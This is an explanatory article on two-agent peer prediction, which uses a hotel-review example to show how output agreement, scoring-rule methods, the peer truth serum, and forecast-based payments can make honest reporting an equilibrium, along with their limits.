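# Peer prediction with two agents: paying for truthful reports that cannot be checked

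## The problem and the tools it needs

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people to report honestly on things that nobody else can check. The designer compares each person's report with that of somebody else who observed the same thing, and bases the payment on how the two reports relate. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the first such method and gave it its name, with online ratings of sellers, films and restaurants in mind. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, list conference reviewing, peer grading by students, and human feedback on language models' answers as more recent uses.

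Peer prediction needs at least two people, and much of the theory starts with two. The usual reason, given in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), is that in a larger group the designer can score each person against just one other member, chosen at random. Miller and colleagues use a third rater to balance the budget, so that the raters in effect pay each other. Their construction needs outside funds if there are only two raters.

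Miller and colleagues give several reasons why a report may be impossible to check against the truth. There may be no objective outcome, as with the "quality" of a product. The outcome may be objective but known only to the person reporting it, as when an appliance's owner reports how often it breaks down. The report may also affect the outcome. For example, a member of an admissions committee who can veto a candidate can always make her own low rating come true. Finally, the truth may become known too late to base payments on it.

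The simplest scheme is to pay a flat fee for each report. This brings in answers, but Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, point out that some people will answer many questions for the money without trying to be accurate. The fee is also the same whatever a person writes, so even a small private motive, such as wanting to be nice or fearing retaliation, can lead her to report dishonestly. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012), add the example of a diner who liked a restaurant but keeps quiet about it so that it does not fill up.

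### Two guests and one hotel

The numbers in this example come from Witkowski and Parkes, who use them for a digital camera instead of a hotel. Suppose a hotel is good with probability 0.7 and bad with probability 0.3. A guest has a good stay with probability 0.8 in a good hotel and 0.1 in a bad one. Two guests, Alice and Bob, stay there separately, and neither learns which kind of hotel it is. Each guest observes only whether their own stay was good or bad, and this private observation is the guest's *signal*. The guest then gives the designer a *report*, which may differ from the signal.

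The chance that Alice has a good stay is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

Once the type of hotel is fixed, the two stays are independent, so the chance that both guests have a good stay is

0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.451,

and the chance that both have a bad one is 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.271. The remainder splits evenly between the two mixed cases, at 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.139 each.

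| | Bob: good stay | Bob: bad stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: good stay** | 0.451 | 0.139 | 0.590 |
| **Alice: bad stay** | 0.139 | 0.271 | 0.410 |
| **Total** | 0.590 | 0.410 | 1.000 |

This joint table is the *prior*, the probabilities of every pair of signals before either guest has observed anything. After her stay, Alice knows which row she is in, and dividing that row by its total gives her *posterior*, her new probabilities for Bob's signal. If her stay was good, she puts the chance that Bob's was good at 0.451 / 0.590 = 0.764. If it was bad, she puts it at 0.139 / 0.410 = 0.339. Her stay changes her prediction because it is evidence about the hotel, and Bob stayed there too. A good stay raises her probability that the hotel is good from 0.7 to 0.949, and a bad one lowers it to 0.341.

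Peer prediction relies on Alice's stay changing what she expects Bob to report. She puts the probability that he will say "good" at 0.764 after a good stay and 0.339 after a bad one. The designer cannot see Alice's stay but does see Bob's report, and so can offer her bets on it. A bet that Bob will say "good" is worth more to Alice after a good stay, so her choice of bet can reveal which kind of stay she had. Bets can separate the two kinds of stay only if they leave her with different beliefs about Bob, a requirement known in the literature as *stochastic relevance*.

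Real stays vary more than the labels "good" and "bad" suggest. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) replaces the two signals with a continuous range but still allows only two reports. It finds that schemes which reward honesty in the two-signal model generally stop doing so, because a guest whose stay was near the threshold between "good" and "bad" may gain by reporting the wrong label.

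### Strategies and equilibrium

A *strategy* is a rule that turns signals into reports, possibly with some randomness. With two signals, Alice's strategy consists of two numbers, the probabilities that she reports "good" after a good stay and after a bad one. Honesty is the pair (1, 0). The pair (0, 1) is *relabelling*, in which she calls good stays bad and bad stays good. When the two numbers are equal, the strategy is *uninformative*, because her report doesn't depend on her stay. Examples are always saying "good", which is (1, 1), and tossing a coin, which is (0.5, 0.5).

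*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) treats every strategy as a *garbling* of the signal, meaning any fixed or random processing that adds no information, with honesty as the trivial case. If a guest reports half of her bad stays as "good", the pair (1, 0.5), her "good" reports include some bad stays. A "good" from her then implies only a 0.655 chance that Bob had a good stay, compared with 0.764 if she were honest. Her "bad" still implies a 0.339 chance, so the gap between the two narrows from 0.425 to 0.316. No garbling can widen this gap, because each garbled report is a mixture of the two original signals.

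The standard analysis assumes that Alice and Bob choose their strategies without talking to each other and that each cares only about their own expected payment. A pair of strategies is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if neither agent can raise their expected payment by switching, given their signal, the beliefs that follow from it and the other's strategy. The equilibrium is *strict* if every switch lowers the expected payment of the agent who switches.

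Peer prediction differs from a flat fee in making honesty strictly better than misreporting, which is the difficult part. Miller and colleagues observe that without payments, any combination of strategies is an equilibrium, including honesty, because nobody gains or loses by changing her report. The same is true with a constant payment. Witkowski and Parkes acknowledge in a footnote that a designer content with weak incentives could simply pay everyone the same amount.

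### Proper scoring rules

Suppose Bob's stay were public and the designer wanted to know Alice's belief about it. She could ask Alice for a *forecast*, a probability *q* that Bob had a good stay, and pay her by a *scoring rule*, a formula that depends on *q* and on what happened. The rule is *proper* if Alice maximises her expected payment by forecasting what she really believes. It is *strictly proper* if any other forecast gives her a lower expected payment (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

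The idea predates peer prediction by half a century. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Glenn Brier was the first to look, in 1950, for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly, and John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

The *logarithmic rule* pays ln *q* if Bob's stay was good and ln(1 − *q*) if it was bad. If Alice's true belief is *p*, her expected payment is

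*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

To find the best forecast, differentiate with respect to *q*:

*p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*).

This is positive while *q* is below *p*, zero at *q* = *p* and negative above it, so the expected payment peaks only at the true belief. For instance, Alice's belief after a bad stay is 0.339. Forecasting 0.339 earns her −0.640 on average, while forecasting 0.59, her belief before the stay, earns −0.768.

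The *quadratic rule* pays 2*q* − *q*² if Bob's stay was good and 1 − *q*² if it was bad. Forecasting *q* instead of her true belief *p* lowers Alice's expected payment by exactly (*p* − *q*)², so the same forecast of 0.59 lowers it by 0.251², or about 0.063. Witkowski and Parkes infer that if the designer allows only certain forecasts, Alice picks the one closest to her belief. The logarithmic rule lacks this property.

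Adding a constant to all payments, or multiplying them by a positive constant, doesn't change which forecast is best, so the designer can raise the logarithmic rule's negative payments above zero and scale them to her budget. But she can't guarantee a minimum payment under that rule if forecasts may come arbitrarily close to zero, because the penalty for calling an event nearly impossible and then seeing it happen has no limit. Quadratic payments stay between 0 and 1. The statistics literature often reverses the sign, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that most recent work treats scores as penalties to minimise. Their Brier score, (*q* − 1)² or *q*² depending on the outcome, is 1 minus the quadratic payment above.

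However, the designer cannot observe Bob's stay, only his report, so a scoring rule applied to that report rewards Alice for predicting what Bob will *say*. If Bob is honest, his report matches his stay, and Alice's best forecast is her posterior. If Bob always says "good", her best forecast is a probability of 1 that he says "good", whatever her own stay was like. A proper scoring rule therefore carries over to peer prediction only if the other person is honest too.

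### How strong a guarantee

How much that condition matters depends on the scheme. Suppose the designer pays each guest 1 euro if the two reports match and nothing otherwise. If Bob is honest, Alice should be honest too, because she matches him with probability 0.764 by saying "good" after a good stay and with probability 0.661 by saying "bad" after a bad stay. Honesty is a strict equilibrium here, and each guest earns 0.451 + 0.271 = 0.722 euros on average.

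Even this much depends partly on a lucky choice of numbers. Miller and colleagues describe an eBay seller with a stellar record. A buyer who has a bad experience with this seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so she would hide her bad experience if the site paid her for agreeing with the next buyer.

In the hotel example, the matching scheme fails in a different way. If both guests say "good" regardless of their stays, each collects a euro every time. This is also an equilibrium, and it pays more than honesty while requiring no attention. Honesty is also not always Alice's best reply to Bob's strategy. If he relabels, an honest Alice matches him only 27.8% of the time, and she would do better to relabel too.

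| Guarantee | What it promises Alice | Common names |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty is an equilibrium | If Bob is honest, honesty pays her best | truthful; strictly truthful if everything else pays less |
| Honesty is the best-paid equilibrium | In addition, no other pair of strategies pays her more than joint honesty | informed-truthful; strongly truthful |
| Honesty is a dominant strategy | Whatever Bob does, nothing pays her more than honesty | dominantly truthful |

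The two names in the middle row differ in which strategies must pay strictly less than honesty. A strongly truthful scheme pays strictly more when both people are honest than under any other pair of strategies, except when both relabel in the same way. This exception is hard to avoid, since Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a truthful scheme run without knowledge of the prior cannot pay strictly more for honesty than for relabelling. An informed-truthful scheme must pay strictly more for honesty than for uninformative strategies, but other strategies may pay as much as honesty. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) argues that this weaker guarantee addresses the main practical worry, that people could earn as much as an honest reporter without making the effort to form an opinion. Once they have made the effort, they have little reason to lie if no other equilibrium pays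 better.

Authors use these words differently. Kong and Schoenebeck call a mechanism truthful when honesty is an equilibrium. In *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Schoenebeck and Yu (2020) use the word only when honesty also has the highest payment. Kong and Schoenebeck use *focal* for an intermediate case, where honesty gives the largest total payment among equilibria but some pair of strategies that is not an equilibrium might pay more.

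Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, warns that dominance does not include the other properties in the table. Honesty can be each person's best choice whatever the other does, while some joint departure from it would still pay both of them more, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Dominance is also a weaker guarantee when the other person's reports are uninformative. Kong's definition requires honesty to pay strictly more only if Alice believes that an informative peer is telling the truth. Kong also notes that no scheme can induce effort from one person when the others make none, so with two people, no scheme can induce effort from Alice if Bob makes none.

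### The designer's choices

What a designer knows and what she may ask determine which of these guarantees she can offer. She should first establish whether she knows the joint table, or something close to it. If she does, she can make honest reporting a strict equilibrium with a single question and a scoring rule.

If she does not, she needs another source for the missing information. She can ask the guests for forecasts as well as reports. The timing then matters, because a travel site can ask at booking, after the stay or both. She can also bring in a third person. Or she can ask only for signals, which the literature calls a *minimal* scheme, and put many similar questions to the same two people, using the pattern across their answers in place of the table. Schemes that run without the prior are called *detail-free*. Those that use many questions differ in how many they need and in what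 they assume about how the two people's signals are related.

In any of these schemes, the designer must also consider whether the two agents could coordinate on an answer without observing anything, how large the payments must be to justify the effort of observing, and how much each agent's payment will vary by chance.

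## One question when the designer knows how answers are related

### Paying for a match

The matching scheme is called *output agreement*. Its best-known use is the ESP game, an online game for labelling images. The game, described in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004), pairs players at random, shows both the same image and gives them no way to communicate. Each player types guesses at what the partner is typing. Once both have typed the same word, they score points and move on to the next image. Players usually describe the image, though nobody asks them to, because it is the only thing they have in common.

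In four months, 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Von Ahn and Dabbish then showed 20 of the images, with six labels each, to 15 people who had never played. These judges said that they would use about 85% of the labels to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and that under 2% of the labels had nothing to do with the image. According to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013), Google licensed the game in 2006 and ran its own version until September 2011.

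Each image has only two players, but the game pairs them at random from a crowd, and strangers can't easily arrange to type "a" every time. A designer who has only Alice and Bob lacks this protection.

Players tended to agree first on general words, such as "man" or "picture", so the game made each agreed word a "taboo" word that later pairs could not use for that image. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) explains why matching favours general answers. A player who recognises a woodcock may still type "bird", because the partner may not know the species. A fact is *common knowledge* if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. If both players can tell dogs from other animals but only one can recognise a dachshund, it is common knowledge that a picture shows a dog, but not that it shows a dachshund.

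Waggoner and Chen prove that, for any question and whatever the players know, output agreement has a strict equilibrium in which both players give the best answer that common knowledge supports. Both work out the same answer from the same facts, so they match exactly, and either player would be paid less for any other answer.

In the hotel example, Alice's stay never tells her for certain what Bob's was like, so the prior is their only common knowledge about the hotel. Suppose the designer asks whether the hotel is more likely good than bad. The prior probability of a good hotel is 0.7, so in this equilibrium both guests say "good", even after a bad stay. Honest reporting is also an equilibrium with these numbers.

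Honest players can also reason their way to a wrong answer. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, the right answer is "yes" in one situation, with probability 0.40, and "no" in two others, with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. Alice always knows the right answer. Bob can recognise only the third situation, so his honest best guess is "yes" in the first two. When Alice knows that the answer is "no", she still puts the chance that Bob will say "yes" at 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.58, so she says "yes" anyway. Bob's best reply is then to say "yes" every time. Their shared answer is wrong 60% of the time, and in the third situation both know it is wrong.

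Waggoner and Chen prove that no other scheme can guarantee more without assuming something about what the players know. If Bob observes nothing, his report can't depend on what Alice saw, so the same report pays her best whatever she saw. A designer who wants private signals must therefore know something about how the two people's observations are related. The rest of this section assumes that the designer knows the joint table.

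### When matching rewards a lie

Suppose the hotel is good with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7. The chance of a good stay is now 0.73. After a good stay, Alice puts the chance that Bob's was good at 0.790. After a bad stay, she still puts it at 0.567, because she probably had bad luck in a good hotel. If Bob is honest, she then matches him 56.7% of the time by saying "good" and 43.3% of the time by telling the truth. Paying for matches therefore rewards guests for lying after a bad stay, when their honest reports would be the most informative.

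With the other figures unchanged, honesty is an equilibrium under matching only if the prior probability of a good hotel lies between 1/7 and 6/7. To see where these limits come from, consider any table that fixes Alice's payment for each pair of reports. Only two differences in it matter to her choice:

- *G* is how much more she earns by saying "good" than "bad" when Bob says "good".
- *B* is how much more she earns by saying "bad" than "good" when Bob says "bad".

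If she believes that Bob will say "good" with probability *q*, then saying "good" beats saying "bad" by

*qG* − (1 − *q*)*B*.

When *G* + *B* is positive, she should say "good" if *q* is above the threshold

*t* = *B* / (*G* + *B*)

and "bad" if it is below. Every payment table for two yes-or-no reports therefore sets a single threshold, and honesty is a strict equilibrium only if one posterior lies above it and the other below. If *G* + *B* is zero, the same report is best whatever she believes. If it is negative, a higher *q* makes "bad" more attractive, which is the wrong way round, since a good stay always raises *q* in this model.

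Paying 1 euro for any match makes *G* and *B* both 1, so the threshold is 0.5. This is between the posteriors for a prior of 0.7 (0.339 and 0.764), but below both posteriors for a prior of 0.9 (0.567 and 0.790).

No single table works for every prior. If the hotel is good with probability 0.1, the posteriors are 0.117 and 0.429. The threshold would have to be below 0.429 for this hotel and above 0.567 for the one with the 0.9 prior. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2018) cites the general result that when agents answer one question and report only their signals, no scheme is truthful for every prior they might share.

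The threshold also explains what goes wrong when impressions are finer than "good" and "bad". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* gives an example in which each person's impression is the sum of a shared quality and private noise, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The designer pays for matches and asks people to say "high" if their impression is above 0.1. Someone with an impression of 0.11 should say "high", but thinks there is only a 48% chance that the other person's impression is above 0.1, and so says "low". This raises the cut-off people use, perhaps to 0.13, where the same reasoning applies, and eventually everyone says "low". Only a cut-off of exactly 0 can last, and even then the smallest error makes it drift. The problem would not show up in an analysis with two signals, because with the cut-off at 0.1 the average person on either side of it still expects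 the other to agree.

### Weighting matches by how common the answer is

The designer can move the threshold by paying different amounts for the two kinds of match. Suppose she pays 1/P(good) when both guests say "good", 1/P(bad) when both say "bad", and nothing otherwise, where P is the prior frequency of each answer. The threshold becomes

*t* = (1/P(bad)) / (1/P(good) + 1/P(bad)) = P(good).

This always lies between the two posteriors, because the prior is their weighted average. For the hotel with the 0.9 prior,

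0.73 × 0.790 + 0.27 × 0.567 = 0.73.

A match on "good" now pays 1 / 0.73 = 1.37 euros and a match on "bad" pays 1 / 0.27 = 3.70. After a bad stay, Alice expects 0.433 × 3.70 = 1.60 euros from honesty and 0.567 × 1.37 = 0.78 from lying. After a good stay she expects 1.08 from honesty and 0.78 from lying. If she doesn't pay attention and always gives the same answer while Bob is honest, she earns exactly 1 euro on average, whichever answer she picks. Honesty earns her 1.22. (Two guests who both always say "bad" would earn much more, a problem that matching has too.)

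*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) uses this idea in a mechanism of the same name. People report in successive rounds, with possibly only two people per round, and the designer publishes the frequencies of all reports so far. Newcomers gradually adopt these frequencies as their prior, so the designer needs to know that prior only approximately.

Faltings and colleagues compare the beliefs that the two payment rules require. Plain matching requires each person to think the other most likely observed the same thing she did. That is reasonable if both count the customers in the same restaurant at the same moment, but less so for an unhappy buyer of a well-regarded product. The peer truth serum requires only that a person's observation raises the probability she gives that answer by a larger factor than the probability she gives any other. With two possible answers, any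 positive correlation between the two people's observations is enough.

With more answers, this condition can fail. A four-star stay might raise the probability that the other guest reports five stars by a larger factor than the probability that they report four. The guest would then do better to report five stars.

### Scoring the forecast behind the report

The method of Miller and colleagues avoids this restriction. It works for any number of answers as long as different signals lead to different posteriors, which fails only by coincidence. It has four steps:

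1. From the prior, the designer works out what a guest with each kind of stay should believe about the other guest's stay.
2. She asks Alice and Bob separately whether their stays were good or bad.
3. She turns Alice's report into the forecast it implies. In the hotel with the 0.7 prior, "good" becomes 0.764 and "bad" becomes 0.339.
4. She scores that forecast against Bob's report with a strictly proper scoring rule, and then does the same for Bob with the roles reversed.

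When Alice chooses a report, she is choosing one of two forecasts of Bob's report. If Bob is honest, one of these forecasts is her true belief, and it gives her the highest expected payment because the scoring rule is strictly proper. She doesn't have to state a probability or use Bayes' rule.

Under the logarithmic rule, a guest with a bad stay who reports it honestly expects −0.640, the score of an accurate forecast. If she says "good" instead, she expects

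0.339 × ln 0.764 + 0.661 × ln 0.236 = −1.047.

After a good stay, a guest earns −0.546 by being honest and −0.924 by lying. The method also works for the hotel with the 0.9 prior, where matching failed. A guest with a bad stay there expects −0.684 from honesty and −0.810 from lying.

All of these payments are negative, so nobody would take part voluntarily. Because only a few pairs of reports are possible, the designer can find the worst score and add its size to every payment. Here the worst score is ln 0.236 = −1.446, which Alice gets if she says "good" and Bob says "bad". Adding 1.446 gives the following payments to Alice, in euros:

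| | Bob says "good" | Bob says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice says "good"** | 1.177 | 0 |
| **Alice says "bad"** | 0.364 | 1.032 |

If both guests are honest, each earns 0.861 euros on average. This table's threshold is 0.559, while the quadratic rule would put it at 0.552, halfway between the two posteriors. With two answers, the Miller method is another way to choose a threshold that separates the posteriors. With more answers, it does something that weighted matching can't always do.

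Neither guest may see the other's report before submitting their own. If Bob knew that Alice had said "good", he would earn 1.177 under this table for saying the same and 0.364 for disagreeing, so he would copy her whatever his stay was like. He would also copy a "bad" report. For raters who report in sequence, Miller and colleagues suggest keeping the last few reports secret until all of them are in, which with two guests means keeping both secret.

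Miller and colleagues also cover the case where guests can have more distinct impressions than there are reports, provided there are only two kinds of hotel and better stays are stronger evidence of a good one. The designer divides the range of possible beliefs about the hotel into equal intervals, one for each report, and pays each report under the quadratic rule as if the guest's belief were at the middle of its interval. The quadratic rule leads a guest to choose the available forecast nearest her own belief, so she picks the interval that contains it. With two reports, "good" then means that her stay left her thinking the hotel more likely good than bad. Miller and colleagues leave open whether this method can be extended to more than two kinds of hotel.

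### Who pays

With three or more raters, the designer needs no money of her own. Suppose a third guest, Carol, also stayed at the hotel. The designer scores Alice against Bob, Bob against Carol, and Carol against Alice. She pays Alice her own score minus Bob's, Bob his own minus Carol's, and Carol her own minus Alice's. The three payments add up to zero. The score subtracted from Alice's payment depends only on Bob's and Carol's reports, so her incentive to be honest doesn't change.

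The drawback is that raters with the same quality of information gain nothing on average, and some lose money. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting a deposit in advance, large enough to cover the loss from the worst score, so that no rater can refuse to pay.

With only Alice and Bob, the score subtracted from Alice's payment would have to be Bob's, which depends on her own report. Under the logarithmic rule, the probability of the pair of reports cancels out of the difference between the two scores, leaving

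ln P(Bob's report) − ln P(Alice's report).

Alice now earns most by giving whichever answer is rarer, here "bad", and her stay makes no difference.

No formula for dividing a fixed total between the two guests can make honesty a strict equilibrium for both. The sum *G* + *B* equals a guest's payments for the two matches minus the payments for the two mismatches, and it must be positive for each guest if both are to be honest. But when the total is fixed, whatever one guest gains from a match the other loses, so the two guests' sums add up to zero and cannot both be positive. A designer with two reporters therefore has to bring in outside money.

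### A prior that is shared, known and roughly right

The Miller method requires Alice and Bob to have the same prior and the designer to know it. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the prior from past ratings. A site could group its hotels by the share of good ratings they have received, say from 10% to 90% in steps of ten, and count how many fall into each group. Witkowski and Parkes object that the site doesn't need the method if people rated honestly without incentives, and can't learn the true prior from their ratings if they didn't.

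Radanovic and Faltings offer a way round this for a designer with a long stream of reporters. She uses frequency-weighted matching and tries different values of P(good) on successive groups. If the value is too low, matching on "good" pays so well that everyone says "good", and if it is too high, everyone says "bad". People report honestly only at values in between, where their reports also disagree most often, so she can look for the value that produces the most disagreement. Radanovic and Faltings prove that the search can be run so that the number of dishonest reports grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. Two guests and one question provide too little data for this search.

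A guest may also know something that the designer doesn't. Miller and colleagues point out that if she thinks the designer will turn her honest report into the wrong forecast, she may choose a dishonest one that comes closer to what she believes. How wrong can the designer's prior be before this happens? The threshold rule gives an answer for the hotel. Suppose the designer sets her payments for a prior of 0.7, while the guests actually hold some other prior. If they agree with her about how often good and bad hotels produce good stays, honesty remains an equilibrium over these ranges:

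| Payment rule | Threshold | Guests' prior for a good hotel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 euro for any match | 0.500 | 0.143 to 0.857 |
| Quadratic rule | 0.552 | 0.185 to 0.891 |
| Logarithmic rule | 0.559 | 0.193 to 0.896 |
| Match weighted by frequency | 0.590 | 0.226 to 0.913 |

These margins are wide, but they assume that guests care only about the payment. Suppose the hotel's owner gives a voucher worth 0.30 euros for each "good" report. Under the logarithmic payments above, a guest with a bad stay now lies if she thinks the chance that Bob will say "good" is above 0.397, instead of 0.559. The highest prior at which guests still report honestly falls from 0.896 to 0.768.

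The margin can disappear if the designer also tries to save money. In *Minimum payments that reward honest reputation feedback* (2006), Jurca and Faltings replaced scoring-rule formulas with linear optimisation to find the cheapest payments that still make honest reporting the most profitable choice. In *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments* (2007), they report that this can cut the cost by up to a factor of ten, but they also show that the result is fragile. In their example, a product is good with probability 0.8, and buyers see high quality with probability 0.9 from a good product and 0.2 from a bad one. Reporting costs a buyer 0.01, measured as a share of the price, and lying brings an outside gain of 0.05. The cheapest payments are 0.083 if both reports are "high", 0.15 if both are "low" and nothing if they differ.

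Now suppose that one buyer's prior is 0.82 instead of 0.80. After a bad experience, she puts the chance that the next buyer will report "high" at 0.45, where the designer assumed 0.43. Honesty earns her 0.082, while lying earns 0.087 including the outside gain, so this small error in the prior is enough to make her lie. The optimisation makes such sensitivity almost inevitable, because it lowers the payments until an honest buyer with exactly the expected beliefs is barely better off than a liar.

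Jurca and Faltings respond by designing payments that make honesty profitable for every prior within a chosen distance of the designer's. They tested this on 2,000 randomly generated problems with two to five possible answers. Tolerating errors of up to ten percentage points made the payments cost about ten times as much on average. They note that their constraints are stricter than necessary, so a better method might provide the same tolerance at a lower cost.

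## One question when the designer does not know: adding forecasts or a third person

A designer who has just listed a new hotel may not know how often its guests enjoy their stays, or how closely two guests tend to agree. She therefore can't fill in the joint table, which she needs to set the payment threshold. The guests may know more. The schemes in this section assume that Alice and Bob share a prior and know it, but the designer doesn't.

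### Two limits on any payment

No payment can separate some pairs of signals, even if the designer knows the whole table. Suppose a bad stay can mean a cold shower or a hard bed, and Alice puts the chance that Bob's stay was good at 0.339 either way. Her payment depends only on her report and Bob's, and she expects the same from Bob in both cases. Each report she could make therefore has the same expected payment after a cold shower as after a hard bed. If reporting "cold shower" pays best after a cold shower, it also pays best after a hard bed.

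Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, prove this for any payment rule and any question whose truthful answer differs between the two signals. Peer prediction therefore needs stochastic relevance. With two people and a known table, stochastic relevance is also sufficient, because the Miller method works whenever it holds.

With more people the condition is easier to meet, because it then concerns everyone else's signals combined. Suppose Bob and Carol each toss a coin, and Alice sees only whether the two coins match. She learns nothing about either coin alone, so no payment that compares her report with just one of theirs can make honesty strictly best. But she does learn whether their reports will agree, and the designer can pay her for predicting that. Scoring each member of a group against one random peer can therefore discard information.

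The other limit is that the designer may not know the prior. If two guests report only their signals, no payment table works for every prior, as the hotels with priors of 0.1 and 0.9 showed. Radanovic and Faltings (2013) prove in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* that this holds for any number of people.

Adding guests doesn't help, even if there are many, all alike. Let *D* be the extra amount Alice earns by saying "good" instead of "bad", which may depend on how many of the others say "good". Suppose the guests are almost certain that 60% of stays at the hotel are good. Alice's own stay then barely changes what she expects the others to report. But for Alice to prefer the truth, the average value of *D* must be positive after a good stay and negative after a bad one. As the guests approach certainty, these two averages converge, so at 60% the average must be zero.

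The same argument applies at every other percentage. The average of *D* is a polynomial in the share of good stays, and a polynomial can be zero everywhere only if all its coefficients are zero. So *D* must be zero no matter how many of the others say "good", and Alice's payment doesn't depend on her report.

Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, apply their argument about peers who observe nothing to forecasts and every other kind of question, but stochastic relevance already excludes such peers. Radanovic and Faltings's theorem is a bigger problem for a designer, because it applies to hotels where she could get honest reports if she knew the table. Faltings and colleagues add that if people may also differ in how they update their beliefs, payments based on signals alone can't guarantee even that the published average settles at the true frequencies.

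Economists often rely on the *revelation principle*, which lets a designer consider only schemes that ask people directly for their private information. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) shows that the principle fails when the designer doesn't know the prior, unless each signal leads to the same beliefs under every prior she thinks possible. Hotels do not meet this condition. After a bad stay, Alice's belief is 0.339 if the prior is 0.7 and 0.567 if it is 0.9. The designer can't tell from a report of "bad" what Alice expects of Bob, so the obvious remedy is to ask her.

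### Dividing a match by the peer's forecast

Radanovic and Faltings propose a scheme that needs only one peer:

1. Alice and Bob each report a signal and forecast the probability of each report the other might make.
2. If their reports match, Alice earns 1 divided by the probability that Bob gave to her answer. If they differ, she earns nothing for this part.
3. Alice also earns a score for her own forecast, under a strictly proper scoring rule applied to Bob's report. The designer pays Bob in the same way.

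Written out, if *x* stands for a report, *y* for a forecast and *R* for the scoring rule, a match pays Alice

1 / *y*Bob(*x*Alice) + *R*(*y*Alice, *x*Bob),

and a mismatch pays only the second term. Her forecast affects Bob's reward for matching but not her own, so the scoring rule alone decides which forecast is best for her.

Suppose Bob is honest and the hotel has the 0.7 prior. If Bob's stay was good, his forecast for "good" is 0.764, so a match on "good" pays Alice 1 / 0.764 = 1.31 euros. If his stay was bad, his forecast for "bad" is 0.661, so a match on "bad" pays her 1 / 0.661 = 1.51 euros. After a good stay, Alice expects 0.764 × 1.31 = 1 euro from honesty and 0.236 × 1.51 = 0.36 euros from lying. After a bad stay, she expects 0.661 × 1.51 = 1 euro from honesty and 0.339 × 1.31 = 0.44 euros from lying.

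The designer didn't use the table for any of this, because Bob's forecast adjusts the threshold for each hotel. If the prior is 0.9, where plain matching fails, an honest report still earns 1 euro, while calling a bad stay good earns 0.72 euros. If the prior is 0.1, an honest report again earns 1 euro, while calling a good stay bad earns 0.65 euros.

With any number of answers, honesty earns 1 on average from the matching part. Saying *x* after observing *s* earns

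P(peer observes *x*, given *s*) / P(peer observes *x*, given *x*).

A lie therefore pays less than 1 if, for each answer *x*, people who observed *x* give it a higher probability than anyone else does. Radanovic and Faltings call this the *self-predicting* condition. In their example with three answers, a person who observed 0 gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to her peer answering 0, 1 and 2. If she were paid for matching her peer, she would report 1. Someone who observed 1 gives 1 a probability of 0.6, and someone who observed 2 gives 2 a probability of 0.5. Under the new scheme, the person who observed 0 therefore expects 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 from reporting 1, 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.60 from reporting 2, and 1 from honestly reporting 0.

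If Alice's and Bob's signals are interchangeable, as in the hotel table, this condition is the same one the peer truth serum needs. The forecast replaces the designer's knowledge of how common each answer is, but it doesn't help with harder cases such as the guest with the four-star stay.

Radanovic and Faltings prove that this is partly unavoidable with three or more answers. No scheme works for every prior if it pays for the answer and the forecast separately, so that neither payment depends on the other. They leave open whether a condition other than self-prediction would also work.

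The scheme is also vulnerable to collusion. If both guests always say "good" and forecast it with certainty, each earns 2 euros under the quadratic rule, compared with an average of 1.80 for honesty. They can earn much more together if Bob forecasts only a 1% chance that Alice will say "good" and both then say it. Alice collects 100 euros for the match, while the poor forecast costs Bob less than 1 euro. The designer can cap the reward for a match at 5 euros by treating any forecast below 20% as 20% when she divides by it. The cap does not affect honest guests at any of the three hotels.

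### A strict guest and a lenient one

The scheme assumes that the same experience would lead either Alice or Bob to the same belief about the other. According to *Simple bets to elicit private signals* (2021), methods that add a forecast to an answer about a single item commonly require this assumption, which allows people to differ only in the signal they received.

Now suppose the two guests have different standards. Another hotel is equally likely to be good or bad, and the designer asks each guest whether they would recommend it. Alice is strict. She would recommend a good hotel half the time and a bad one 10% of the time. Bob would always recommend a good hotel, and a bad one 60% of the time. The joint table is then:

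| | Bob: yes | Bob: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: yes** | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| **Alice: no** | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| **Total** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Alice's opinion is still informative. She puts the chance that Bob will say "yes" at 0.933 if she would recommend the hotel and 0.743 if she wouldn't. A designer who knew the table could use the Miller method as before.

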